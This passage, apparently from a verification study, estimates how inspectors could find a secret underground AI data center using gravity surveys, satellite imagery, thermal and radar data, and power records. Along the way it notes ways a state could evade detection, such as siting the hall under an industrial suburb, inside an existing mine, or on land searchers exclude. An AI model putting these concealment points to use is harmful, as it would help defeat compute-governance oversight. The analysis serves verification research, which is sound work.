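A ground survey with gravity meters needs a grid of stations. At a spacing of 100 meters, the hall's center would be at most 71 meters horizontally from the nearest station, close enough for that station to record at least half the peak anomaly. Covering the country would require 960 million stations. A crew measuring 100 a day would take 9.6 million days.

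The third option is to plant vibration sensors and listen for machinery. One per square kilometer comes to about 10 million.

| Method | Spacing | Whole country | Suspected site of 4 km² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airborne gradiometer | Lines 200 m apart | 48 million line-km, 48,000 aircraft-days | 20 line-km, a few minutes on the lines |
| Gravity meter on the ground | 100 m grid | 960 million stations, 9.6 million crew-days | 400 stations, 4 crew-days |
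| Vibration sensors | 1 km grid | 9.6 million sensors | 4 to 9 sensors |

A flying rate of 1,000 kilometers a day is optimistic. The aircraft in Ireland's national survey averages 200 kilometers an hour, according to Geological Survey Ireland's *Tellus Geophysical Survey* (2017), so it would have to spend five hours a day on the survey lines, plus time for turns and the trip from the airfield. Sander Geophysics' *Tellus Airborne Geophysical Contractor Technical Report 2016* (2016) lists 32,642 kilometers flown over one block near Dublin in 89 flights between June 29 and October 31, 2015, an average of 367 kilometers a flight and about 260 kilometers a calendar day.

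Surveys in British Columbia went a little faster. A Geoscience BC (2018) report describes a block where about 42,300 kilometers were flown from late June to early November, or some 320 kilometers a day. Gravity is the closest match to the search imagined here, and Sander Geophysics' *Airborne Gravity Survey* (2008) records 25,499 kilometers flown in 70 days, or about 360 a day. But its lines were 2,000 meters apart, ten times the spacing the hall requires.

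At these rates, 48 million line-kilometers would take between 130,000 and 185,000 aircraft-days. A fleet of 100 aircraft would need about four or five years, compared with 16 months at the assumed rate. None of these surveys took place in midwinter. Surveyors also usually fly perpendicular tie lines to check their data, which added about a tenth to the flying near Dublin.

The assumed rate for ground gravity is probably optimistic too. Measuring 100 stations in an eight-hour day leaves less than five minutes for each, including the walk from the previous one. The microgal survey of tropical terrain described earlier covered 24 square kilometers in seven days, and at that pace one team would need about 7,700 years to cover the reference country. Elo reports in *IUGG Annual Report 2004* that the Geological Survey of Finland, a national agency, measured 24,951 gravity stations in one year. At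 that rate, the agency would need about 38,000 years to measure 960 million.

A coarser grid, with stations 200 meters apart, would cut the work to 2.4 million crew-days. Some station would always be within about 140 meters of the hall's center and would record an anomaly of about 35 microgal. But the evidence would be much weaker, because the small anomaly may appear at only one or two stations.

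The spacing of vibration sensors depends on the ground. For the highest frequencies of interest, Happer and colleagues put the best separation at 400 to 1,200 meters in rock but only 40 to 120 meters in soil. In soil, the country would need close to a billion sensors. At least three must detect the same machine before analysts can locate it. Unlike aircraft, sensors record continuously, so they can catch a facility that runs only some of the time. They also keep producing false alarms. If each of 9.6 million sensors produced one false alarm a year, from a pump or a truck for example, analysts would have about 26,000 a day.

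### What national surveys have managed

Several countries have flown geophysical surveys of all or much of their territory, so the arithmetic can be compared with what they achieved. Finland's survey is closest in design to the search imagined here. Low-level flights covered the whole country between 1973 and 2007, at a height of about 40 meters and mostly along lines 200 meters apart, according to the Geological Survey of Finland's description of its uranium map, *Aeroradiometrinen uraanikartta*. In 2004, according to Elo, the program covered 11,000 square kilometers. At that pace, surveying the reference country would take about 870 years.

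Complete coverage did not give Finland a map of what lies deep underground. The Geological Survey of Finland's *Locating Natural Resources Within the Earth Depends on Geophysics* (2025) says that the national data reaches only a few meters down, although modern systems can reach hundreds. The old data would not help find a hall at 100 meters. The agency's gravity data is much sparser. According to an agency catalog entry, regional surveys since the early 1970s have covered about 30 percent of the land, with 1 to 8 stations per square kilometer, compared with 100 in this report's example grid.

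Ireland finished its survey more recently. Geological Survey Ireland's *Ireland completes airborne geophysics survey* reports over 440,000 kilometers flown in 16 years. The aircraft flew at 60 meters and recorded magnetic fields, the ground's electrical response and natural radioactivity. The instruments were too delicate to fly in rain, wind or cloud. The reference survey is about 110 times as long, so it would take more than 1,700 years at the Irish pace.

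Both programs had modest budgets and no reason to hurry, so a determined government could finish in less time than the centuries their pace implies. Geological Survey Ireland's *Supply of Airborne Geophysical Survey Service to the Tellus Programme* (2021), a public contract notice, led to an award of €2.79 million for about 120,000 line-kilometers, or €23 per kilometer. At that rate, 48 million kilometers would cost €1.1 billion. The 100,000 chips in the hall would cost about twice as much, $2.5 billion at an assumed $25,000 each. Gravity gradiometry costs more than the Irish measurements, and a program this large would have to build aircraft and train crews, but a major power could pay for it.

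The United States is a better guide to what a large country can do with more money. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the Earth Mapping Resources Initiative, or Earth MRI, largely to look for critical minerals. The Congressional Research Service's *The USGS Earth Mapping Resources Initiative* (2025) says Congress gave the program $320 million in 2021 and the program spent $129 million on data from 2019 to 2023. An article on Legis1, a site that follows Congress, puts the total spent on data at $199 million. The article also says magnetic and radiometric surveys of suitable resolution covered less than 7 percent of the country when the program began and 23 percent by 2024. If coverage keeps growing at that average rate, the rest will take about 24 more years.

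Single blocks of the program show how much labor is involved. USGS's *Airborne magnetic and radiometric survey, Cuyuna Iron Range, central Minnesota, 2023-2025* (2026) describes 162,000 line-kilometers flown over 22,050 square kilometers. The reference country is 435 times that size. USGS's *Airborne Magnetic and Radiometric Survey* (2026) describes another block, in Nevada, that took about 126,000 line-kilometers. The surveyors there left out tribal lands and wilderness areas, so even a government surveying its own territory did not fly over all of it.

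Australia has covered almost the whole continent with various kinds of modern geophysical data, according to the Geological Survey of Finland. The AusAEM program, which measures the ground's electrical response from aircraft, made this affordable by flying most of its lines about 20 kilometers apart. An instrument with a 200-meter swath would cover 1 percent of the ground at that spacing. That is enough to map rock formations and groundwater across a continent, because they extend for many kilometers and show up on several lines.

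A hall measuring 100 by 200 meters would lie under one or perhaps two flight lines of a Finnish or Irish survey, and most likely under none of an Australian one. Surveyors would also have trouble over towns, where aircraft fly higher for safety. The Irish aircraft climbs to 240 meters over urban areas, and the one in Nevada climbed to 330 over the more populated districts. From those heights, a gradiometer would record a signal of less than 1 eotvos from the hall, against noise of about 5. Building the hall under an industrial suburb would therefore make it harder to detect from the air, and would also give it a good power supply.

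Geologists know these limits and don't expect regional data to pick out a single deposit. The Finnish agency describes large-scale data on the deep crust as "critical guidance for explorers towards a haystack where they may find their needle." Explorers then use more intensive methods on selected ground.

### How false alarms swamp a wide search

The calculation so far includes only the effort of passing an instrument over the ground. Every pass also produces anomalies that somebody has to check. The number worth checking depends on the prior probability, which is the probability of a facility being present, as estimated before the instrument gives its result.

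Divide the country into cells of 1 square kilometer, and suppose that an instrument gives an alarm in 95 percent of cells that contain a facility and 1 percent of those that do not. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability, after an alarm. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a facility is present divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

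For this instrument the ratio is 95, so an alarm at any location multiplies the odds of a hidden facility there by 95. Whether that is good enough depends on the odds before the alarm.

| Area surveyed | Prior for each cell | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole country, one facility | 1 in 9.6 million | 96,000 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 km², even chance of one facility | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 4.5% |
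| One suspected site, 20 percent prior | 1 in 5 | 0.008 | 96% |

An alarm from the same instrument is nearly useless in the first case and very convincing in the last. In the middle case, inspectors who visited all ten or so flagged cells would have a fair chance of finding the facility if there is one, which would be a good result for many purposes. An alarm is more likely right than wrong only when the prior is above about 1 percent. Inspectors who were certain that a facility existed would have to narrow its location to roughly 100 square kilometers to reach that prior.

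Airborne gradiometers would do worse than those error rates suggest. In the Australian trial described earlier, the noise was about 4.7 eotvos at a height where the hall would produce a signal of 5 to 7. If the noise follows a normal distribution, analysts must set the threshold at 11 eotvos to limit false alarms to 1 percent of readings over empty ground. A reading directly above the hall would exceed that threshold only 10 to 20 percent of the time.

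There would also be more false alarms than the table assumes. At that survey's resolution of 150 meters, a square kilometer contains about 45 separate patches, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, so more than a third of empty cells would have at least one. Averaging 12 to 24 passes would bring the error rates down to those in the table, but the fleet would have to make that many passes over the whole country because nobody knows where the hall is.

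Poor detection also reduces the effective width of the swath. If the chance of detecting the hall is 10 to 20 percent across a 200-meter swath, Koopman's effective width is only 20 to 40 meters. One complete set of flights then has a coverage of 0.1 to 0.2, and the random-search formula gives a 10 to 18 percent chance of detecting the hall.

A two-stage search could do much better. Suppose the first survey performed as well as the table assumes and left 96,000 suspicious cells. A ground crew measuring 100 stations a day, at 100 stations per square kilometer, could check one cell a day. A hundred crews would finish in under three years. If their measurements had the same error rates as the first survey, they would cut the false alarms to about 960, with a 90 percent chance that both surveys had flagged the hall. This would be an enormous program, though a large state could probably carry it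 out on its own territory.

However, the second cut depends on the two tests' errors being independent. A second gravity survey removes the false alarms caused by instrument noise but leaves many of those caused by geology. To check those, the crews need to drill or use a method that detects something other than gravity, such as machinery vibrations.

### What ordnance clearance learned

The people who clear unexploded bombs and shells from old firing ranges have dealt with this problem for decades and published their error rates. In 1993 the US Congress ordered trials at Jefferson Proving Ground in Indiana, where the organizers buried inert munitions and invited companies to find them. U.S. Army Environmental Center's *UXO Technology Demonstration Program at Jefferson Proving Ground, Phase III* (1997) recounts the first three rounds. In the second, the better teams found more than 80 percent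 of the ordnance but reported 3 to 20 false alarms for every item actually there. Much of the clutter was old farming debris. Airborne systems and ground-penetrating radar did poorly.

By the third round, in 1996, several teams were finding more than 90 percent. A selection of the results shows that this figure is a poor measure of performance unless false alarms are reported with it.

| Team | Sensors | Ordnance found | False alarms per hectare | False alarms per item found |
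| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SC&A, with Geometrics' data | Electromagnetic and magnetic | 96% | 42 | 3.1 |
| NAEVA | Electromagnetic and magnetic | 94% | 25 | 2.0 |
| GRI | Electromagnetic and magnetic | 93% | 241 | 15.2 |
| Geophex | Electromagnetic and magnetic gradient | 77% | 32 | 3.1 |
| Rockwell | Magnetic | 34% | 26 | 5.7 |

The teams did not all survey the same ground, so small differences in their results mean little. But GRI reported nearly ten times as many false alarms per hectare as NAEVA, though both used the same kinds of sensor and found almost the same share of the ordnance. Even NAEVA's rate comes to about 2,500 false alarms per square kilometer. The U.S. Army Environmental Center concluded that detection had improved since the first round, but the ability to tell ordnance from other objects had not. Digging up a single target by remote control could take half an hour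 or more, so most of the work caused by a false alarm came after the survey.

The organizers changed the test for the fourth round, in 1998. They flagged 160 spots and asked ten teams to say which held ordnance. This was cued measurement, in which a crew already knows where the anomaly is and can spend its time taking dense readings around it. According to the U.S. Army Environmental Center's *UXO Technology Demonstration Program at Jefferson Proving Ground, Phase IV* (1999), 50 of the spots held ordnance and 110 held clutter. The goal was to recognize 95 percent of the ordnance and 75 percent of the clutter.

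No team met the goal. One correctly dismissed more than 75 percent of the clutter while recognizing a fairly high share of the ordnance. The organizers thought the results were better than expected, but not good enough to make a big difference to clearance. Cued measurement good enough to meet the goal would let a team recover 47 or 48 items by digging about 75 holes, whereas a team that couldn't tell ordnance from clutter would have to dig all 160 to recover 50.

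Cued surveys can also use instruments that are poor at searching. Ground-penetrating radar had given disappointing results in the early rounds, but Billings and Kingdon (2008), in *UXO Characterization*, proposed using it to examine anomalies that other sensors had already located. Their report was part of a US Army project to compare cued surveys with the standard approach.

For large ranges, clearance teams now add a stage before the detailed survey. *Frequently Asked Questions about Wide-Area Assessment for Munitions Response Projects* (2010), written by ITRC, a coalition of US state regulators, cites an estimate that up to 80 percent of the larger sites are essentially free of munitions, so surveying all of that ground in detail would be wasteful. Teams start with historical records, which show roughly where the targets and firing points were. Then they look for craters and target markings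 using aerial photographs and lidar, which maps the shape of the ground with laser pulses from an aircraft.

Photographs and lidar can cover thousands of acres a day. Magnetic sensors on a helicopter cover hundreds, and ground vehicles cover tens at most. A thousand acres is about 4 square kilometers, so even a helicopter that covered that much every day would need 2.4 million days to survey the reference country. In a pilot program, ground crews surveyed sample strips covering only 1 to 5 percent of a site and used statistics to estimate where anomalies were concentrated, without trying to find individual shells at this stage. On a former bombing range at Pueblo, Colorado, a helicopter survey detected the known target and a second, previously unknown concentration south of a fence.

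Inspectors could copy the order of work used in ordnance surveys, from records to images to a detailed survey, but they could not expect similar performance. Ordnance is shallow and made of metal, while the hall is 100 meters down and differs from the surrounding rock mainly in being empty. Even for ordnance, according to ITRC, helicopters usually have to fly no higher than 3 meters, and at that height they can detect only medium and large munitions.

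Sampling also fails, because a single compact hall is easy to miss. A survey of 5 percent of the country would have a 5 percent chance of passing over it. Sampling works better on a bombing range, where a target leaves hundreds of fragments over a wide area and a few survey strips will probably hit some of them. Doubtful detections are also easier to check there, since a clearance team can dig, while inspectors looking for a hall would have to drill through 100 meters of rock or persuade the host country to give them access.

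### Leaving most of the country out

A searcher could reasonably argue that nobody needs to survey the full 9.6 million square kilometers used for all these figures, because the hall couldn't be just anywhere. Trucks have to carry away the rock and bring in the equipment, so there must be a road. A load of 130 megawatts needs a large power line or a power station nearby. Some ground is too wet or too weak for building a large cavern at a reasonable cost.

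Koopman's theory supports the objection. He showed how to divide a fixed amount of search effort when some places are more likely than others to contain the target. If the probability is highest at one point and falls in all directions, the searcher should put the most effort at the center, less farther out, and none beyond a certain radius, even though the target might be there. If the search fails, the center becomes less likely, and further effort should extend outward. Earth MRI takes a similar approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, the USGS published a map of about 800 focus areas with potential for critical minerals so that its projects could concentrate on them.

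If roads, power and geology ruled out 90 percent of the country, 4.8 million line-kilometers would remain. If they ruled out 99 percent, the remaining 480,000 would be only slightly more than Ireland has already flown. At the rates achieved in Ireland and British Columbia, ten aircraft could cover that distance in about six months. The objection therefore holds for flying time, which would not always prevent a state from surveying the plausible parts of its own territory.

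Narrowing the search area helps less with false alarms. Ruling out 99 percent of the country leaves 96,000 square kilometers, which would produce 960 false alarms for one facility at a rate of 1 percent per square kilometer. Getting down to the necessary 100 square kilometers or so would mean ruling out 99.999 percent. That takes information about a particular place, such as a satellite image of a new tunnel entrance or a report from someone who has worked there, because general facts about roads and rock can't narrow the search that far.

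A state that knows which land inspectors will skip also has a reason to build there, a problem geologists don't face when they publish a map of focus areas for mineral deposits. The site would need a longer road or its own power plant, and both might be visible from above. Excluding land also limits the search's chance of success. If there's a 20 percent chance that the hall is on the excluded land, even a perfect survey of the rest has only an 80 percent chance of finding it.

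A search can be hard even after such narrowing, as it was in Korea. The demilitarized zone is about 250 kilometers long and 4 wide, or 1,000 square kilometers, and the armies looking for tunnels there knew which way they would run. Happer and colleagues report that the armies had hundreds of people on the task and found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990.

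## Narrowing the search with satellite images

Only information about particular places can narrow a search enough to make false alarms manageable, and satellites can collect such information about every place in a country. One of the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites images a strip about 290 kilometers wide. It can cover the reference country once in about 33,000 kilometers of track, less than one trip around the Earth, while aircraft with gradiometers would have to fly 48 million kilometers. The images show only the surface, so analysts have to look for what the hall's builders and operators leave there.

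### What a buried hall leaves on the surface

Happer and colleagues list portals, heaps of excavated rock and power lines among the signs of underground construction. Comparing images from different dates can also reveal new roads and excavations, and changes in soil composition.

The heap of excavated rock may be the largest of these traces. Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock, so digging out 100,000 cubic meters produces about 150,000 cubic meters of rubble. Piled 10 meters high on average, it would cover 15,000 square meters. Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 meters across, so the heap would fill about 150 of them, while the portal might fit inside one.

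Heat is harder to get rid of than rubble, because the hall produces it for as long as it runs. Nearly all of the 130 megawatts becomes heat, and the surrounding rock can't carry it away fast enough. Heat takes roughly L²/κ to spread a distance L, where κ, the thermal diffusivity of rock, is about one millionth of a square meter per second. For 100 meters, that is about 300 years. The hillside directly above the hall would therefore stay at its normal temperature, and the operator would have to remove the heat through pipes or air shafts.

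Epoch AI's *Methodology* for mapping data centers describes a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI estimates the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implies. At 30 megawatts per tower, the reference hall would need five towers, and it would also need a substation or a power plant. In the United States a substation is usually an open gray slab covered with equipment, but in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

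### From coarse images to a list of candidates

Analysts can start with free, coarse images of the whole search area and buy sharper ones only where something looks promising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending partly on resolution.

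| Images | What an analyst can recognize | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel-2, 10 m pixels | Cleared land, new roads, large buildings, large rock heaps | Free |
| Commercial, 50 cm pixels | Substations, rows of generators, cooling towers | From about $15 per km² |
| Commercial, 30 cm or finer | Individual fans on air-cooled chillers | Up to several hundred dollars per km² |

One set of the cheapest commercial images of the whole reference country would cost $144 million. A government could afford that once, but would soon need another set because construction continues. Images of 1,000 candidate sites, at 25 square kilometers each, would cost $375,000 at the same price per square kilometer.

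Change detection produces many of those candidates. Software aligns two images of the same ground from different dates and marks where they differ. Most of the differences come from harvests, snowmelt, floods and other causes unrelated to construction, so analysts look for lasting changes that resemble building work. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) links such changes in Indian images to planning status. Treaty inspectors could similarly set aside the construction that a state has declared and examine the rest.

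Automated searches of satellite images can already cover the whole world for some kinds of installation. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) maps commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide, using images from the second quarter of 2024, and dates their construction as far back as October 2017. Even these fairly distinctive objects required a special model to filter out false detections, and such filtering usually takes a lot of human work too.

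Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a search for large chicken farms. The first model kept mistaking solar farms, which are also long structures in rows, for chicken farms. Its training images dated from 2014 to 2016, when there were few solar farms to learn from. It also wrongly flagged isolated box stores, stretches of freeway and some pig farms. The developer added examples of these mistakes to the training data and ran the search again.

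That remedy would work less well for an underground hall. Road tunnels, hydropower stations and mines also produce portals and heaps of broken rock, and their heaps may be physically identical to the hall's. If they are, more training examples won't help tell them apart. Analysts would have to use other evidence, such as whether a road comes out on the other side of the mountain.

### How well software recognizes a data center

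The most widely cited figure for above-ground data centers comes from a classifier Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. They conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

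"Reliably" may be too strong, because they don't report how many large data centers the sample contained or how often the classifier flagged other buildings. A perfect score is weaker evidence when the sample is small. If a classifier recognizes all n of the large data centers it is shown, its true detection rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n), at 95 percent confidence. That is 74 percent for a sample of 10, 90 percent for 30 and 99 percent for 300. The false alarm rate determines whether the classifier is useful for searching, since even a low rate would produce an unmanageable number of false alarms across a whole country.

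Still, there is a good physical reason to expect a limit near 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers is therefore unusual beside a building of 2,000 square meters, which is large enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 1 megawatt, operators typically use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 kilowatts the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container.

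The reference hall draws 13 times the limit, and five cooling towers on a hillside with no building next to them would look even more unusual. But the classifier's sample covers buildings that stand in the open. Koopmanschap and Barten say their estimates assume that nobody is hiding the facility. If someone is actively hiding it, they think inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

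A later and better documented test used free images alone. In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) collected 18,756 image tiles from seven continents, each 600 meters square and centered on a known piece of infrastructure, and measured how well seven pretrained image models could learn to identify it. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of real examples it recognizes, and reaches 100 percent only if both are perfect. Although a cooling tower covers only a pixel or two at this resolution, the best model scored 77.6 percent on data centers, close to its 82.1 percent on train stations.

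The best scores for transmission and distribution substations were only 39 and 33 percent, partly because the two types look nearly the same at 10-meter resolution and the labels were unreliable. When the team checked substations in Maine and New Hampshire by hand, only 42 percent clearly belonged to one type or the other.

However, Guthrie and colleagues tested labeling rather than search. Every tile contained infrastructure of some kind, so a model never had to reject a warehouse, a farm or an empty hillside. The reference country would contain about 27 million tiles of that size, nearly all without a data center. Training a model to find underground sites would also be difficult, because the models learned from labeled examples of ordinary data centers, and hardly any examples exist of large ones inside mountains.

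### Finding data centers in practice

Epoch AI's map is probably the best public catalog of large AI data centers, so its methods are a useful guide to what satellite images contribute. In November 2025, according to 404 Media, the map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, the estimate had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

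Epoch AI finds most of its candidates in text, including company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media posts and its own earlier research. For example, the group learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, the researchers looked through satellite images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. Closer images showed buildings that could be data centers and that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

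To tell data centers from warehouses and factories, the group looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. The researchers sometimes find new candidates in the images too, as when they were looking for one of Meta's sites in an Ohio business park and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When they can't find a site in the images, they return to text and use AI tools to look for a more precise address, often in a permit.

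The 46 percent is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, has mostly covered the United States and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. A determined search could presumably find more. But most of the operators were not trying to hide, and many had to file public permits. A state with a secret data center would publish no announcement or permit, so inspectors would lack the sources of most of Epoch AI's candidates.

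Analysts can misjudge a facility from its visible equipment even when no one is trying to hide it. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Such a building may well draw more than 10 megawatts, which is another reason not to treat Clymer's limit as a guarantee.

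The Federation of American Scientists' study examined two known sites in detail. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, a developer was building a 100-megawatt data center. Images from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards, five months before the company announced the project. In April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but images showed workers still laying the foundations. In August, the steel that the analyst could identify was only nearing completion.

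At the other site, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the analyst identified three substations, gas turbines and two kinds of cooling equipment. Calculations from the cooling equipment gave a power draw of 200 to 500 megawatts. This range is consistent with the published figure of 300 megawatts but too wide to be much of a check on it. Earlier aerial photographs had shown 35 turbines at the site, although xAI had permits for only 15. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines.

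So images worked well for checking claims about construction and counting large equipment, but they could not show the chips or what the chips were doing. The Federation of American Scientists also considers such images poorly suited to finding data centers "from scratch," because the buildings may look too generic, and describes automated detection as still "primarily conceptual." The results of Clymer and of Guthrie and colleagues suggest that this assessment is now too pessimistic about recognizing data centers, but neither shows that it is wrong about searching a whole country for them.

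### Searches for missile sites and silos

Studies of military targets provide better evidence about searching large areas. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on fewer than 100 examples of such sites and applied it to about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China, divided into 19.6 million small images. The network flagged about 9,300 of the images, and a second program grouped these into a ranked list of about 2,100 candidate sites.

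With this help, a search took 42 minutes on average. A University of Missouri thesis on the same work, *Application of deep convolutional neural networks to automatic feature/object detection*, reports that assisted searching was 80 times faster than searching by eye and equally accurate, with an F1 of 90 percent.

The reference country is 107 times as large as that study area. At the same rates, an assisted search of it would take about 75 hours. Searching it by eye would take 6,000 hours, which is three years' work for one analyst or about a month's work for a team of 40. The list of candidates would grow to about 220,000. People could check that many images, since each takes seconds, but inspectors could not visit that many places.

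Missile sites are easier to recognize than buried halls because many have launch pads arranged in a standard pattern around a radar. When the overall layout is less reliable, software can look for the parts instead. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) combined separate detections of component objects to rank candidate sites in the same part of China. The same approach could help find an underground data center, because portals, rock heaps, substations and cooling towers are each common, but few places have all four within a kilometer or two of each other.

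In 2021, independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find fields of missile silos that China was building in its northern deserts. The builders had covered the unfinished silos with domes, which hid the work but were distinctive enough to reveal the fields. According to an article from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, researchers who knew what to look for identified three more fields within a month, with room for 320 silos. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the finds.

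That discovery is encouraging for finding large underground projects without spies or inspectors, but the fields were probably easier to spot than a single underground hall would be. Each field repeated the same shape dozens of times or more across open desert. A hall with one or two portals has no such pattern, and its builders could choose a valley that already has mines and quarries.

### Heat seen from orbit

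Thermal cameras in orbit record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, by day or night. They are useful here mainly because they can show whether equipment is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released a 3.5-meter resolution image of a large bitcoin mining center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. The company launched a second satellite with similar resolution in March 2026, and DataCentreNews UK reports that a future constellation could image a site up to 20 times a day.

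Thermal images have also helped with nuclear monitoring. In an experiment that Stanford HAI describes, analysts combined them with ordinary images and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. Work on data centers is at an earlier stage. *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, 2025) names the changing heat signatures of several data centers as a subject for future study.

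All these examples start from a known site. Searching a country for unexplained heat would be harder. The noon sun delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square meter, so the reference hall's 130 megawatts would equal the sunlight falling on just 0.13 square kilometers. Much of the hall's heat would leave as warm, moist air, which a camera records less clearly than a hot surface. Factories, greenhouses and sunlit roofs would cause many false alarms. Images taken on winter nights and a list of known industrial sites to exclude would help.

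### Measuring small movements of the ground

Radar interferometry is the nearest thing to a method that covers a wide area and responds to the cavity itself. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, meaning the point the wave has reached in its cycle, as well as its strength. If the ground moves between two passes, the distance to the satellite changes and so does the phase. A movement d toward or away from the satellite shifts the phase by

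Δφ = 4πd/λ

where λ is the radar's wavelength. The factor is 4π rather than 2π because the wave travels the extra distance twice. In a map of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California that Happer and colleagues reproduce, one full cycle of phase corresponds to 28 millimeters of movement.

Tunneling can cause movements of that size. The crew removes slightly more soil than the finished tunnel occupies, and as the ground gradually closes the gap, the surface above sinks. Happer and colleagues describe a tunnel 4.25 meters in diameter and 13.4 meters deep, in clay at Willington Quay in England. The surface above it had sunk 2.2 centimeters after 23 days and 8 centimeters after 504 days. Because the sinking continues for so long, analysts can detect a tunnel of this kind even if their first image was taken after the digging.

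The sunken strip may be too narrow to detect. Happer and colleagues put its width at 5 to 10 times the tunnel's diameter, or about 20 to 40 meters here. Analysts usually average blocks of pixels to reduce noise, which makes the resolution 2 to 10 times coarser. Averaging 10-meter pixels this way could hide a strip that narrow.

The European Ground Motion Service, part of the European Union's Copernicus program, publishes radar satellite measurements of ground movement for most of Europe. If the reference hall caused the surface to sink by several centimeters, a similar service for the reference country would probably record it. Analysts would still have to distinguish this sinking from movement caused by groundwater pumping, landslides and old mines.

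In hard rock, however, the surface hardly moves. Willington Quay's clay lost a volume equal to about 10 percent of the tunnel's, which Happer and colleagues describe as typical for pipeline tunnels. Strong rock closes in only by flexing. The share of its volume that a round tunnel loses this way is about

2(1 + ν)σ/E

where σ is the pressure of the rock above, E the stiffness of the rock and ν its Poisson's ratio, about 0.25. At a depth of 100 meters σ is about 2.65 megapascals, and E for good granite is around 50,000. The loss is then 0.013 percent, about 750 times less than in the clay.

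For 100,000 cubic meters of galleries, that amounts to 13 cubic meters. If the lost volume ΔV is compact and at depth z, the surface directly above sinks by about (1 − ν)ΔV/πz², or 0.3 millimeters. Badly fractured rock might be a tenth as stiff, which would raise the figure to 3 millimeters, just about measurable over bare, stable ground. Coal mines are much easier to detect because many operators let the roof collapse behind them, which can lower the surface by a meter or more.

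Interferometry may therefore be more useful for studying the hall's surroundings than the hall itself. Comparing two radar images also gives coherence, a measure of how similar the echoes from each patch of ground are. Coherence falls sharply where somebody has dumped rock or graded a road, even if ordinary images show only brown ground before and after. Radar works through cloud and at night, so it can fill gaps in the optical record.

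### What images leave undecided

Change detection needs an image from before the change. The Sentinel-2 archive begins in 2015, and older free images are coarser. If a hall was finished before then, analysts would have to recognize the completed site, which the Federation of American Scientists considers much harder than following construction. Converting an existing mine would be hard to detect even with recent images, because rock heaps, an access road and trucks would attract no attention at a working mine like the one that houses the Intacture data center. New cooling equipment and a larger power supply might be the only visible changes.

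Analysts can roughly estimate how much the builders excavated from the size of the rock heaps. They can measure a heap's height using pairs of images taken from different angles, and dividing the heap's volume by about 1.5 gives the volume of solid rock. But this estimate is unreliable if trucks take some of the rubble elsewhere, or if the mine was already producing rubble. Analysts also can't determine the layout from the heaps. At an ordinary data center, images taken before the roof goes on can show how the racks will be arranged, but an underground facility is never open to view from above during construction.

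Cooling equipment is the best surface evidence of a facility's purpose. A mountain that gives off 130 megawatts of heat day and night is not a storage cavern or a command bunker. But the heat can't distinguish a site that trains AI from a bitcoin mine, like the one in SatVu's image, because the chips used for both give off the same kind of heat.

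## Narrowing the search with power and chip records

The reference hall gives off 130 megawatts of heat, so it must draw the same amount of electricity. That comes to 1.14 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as 130,000 American homes use, based on the figure of 1,000 homes per megawatt in Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023).

The size of the supply limits how the builders can deliver it. Large consumers usually receive power over three wires, and the current in each is

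I = P/(√3 × V)

where P is the power and V the voltage between the wires. At 220,000 volts the hall needs about 340 amperes, which one ordinary transmission line can carry. At 10,000 volts, a common voltage for local distribution, it would need 7,500 amperes and perhaps twenty heavy cables. The builders will therefore want a high-voltage line and a substation to lower the voltage. Someone has to plan that connection, reserve capacity for it and meter it, so a hall on the public grid should appear in a utility's records as well as in satellite images.

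### From the national grid to a short list

National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal a single hall. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from IDCA, a trade body, puts the load of China's data centers at 8.5 gigawatts, or 0.8 percent of the country's electricity use. This implies that the country uses about 1,060 gigawatts on average, roughly 8,000 times as much as the hall. If 5 percent of that is lost in wires and transformers, the losses alone equal the power used by about 400 such halls.

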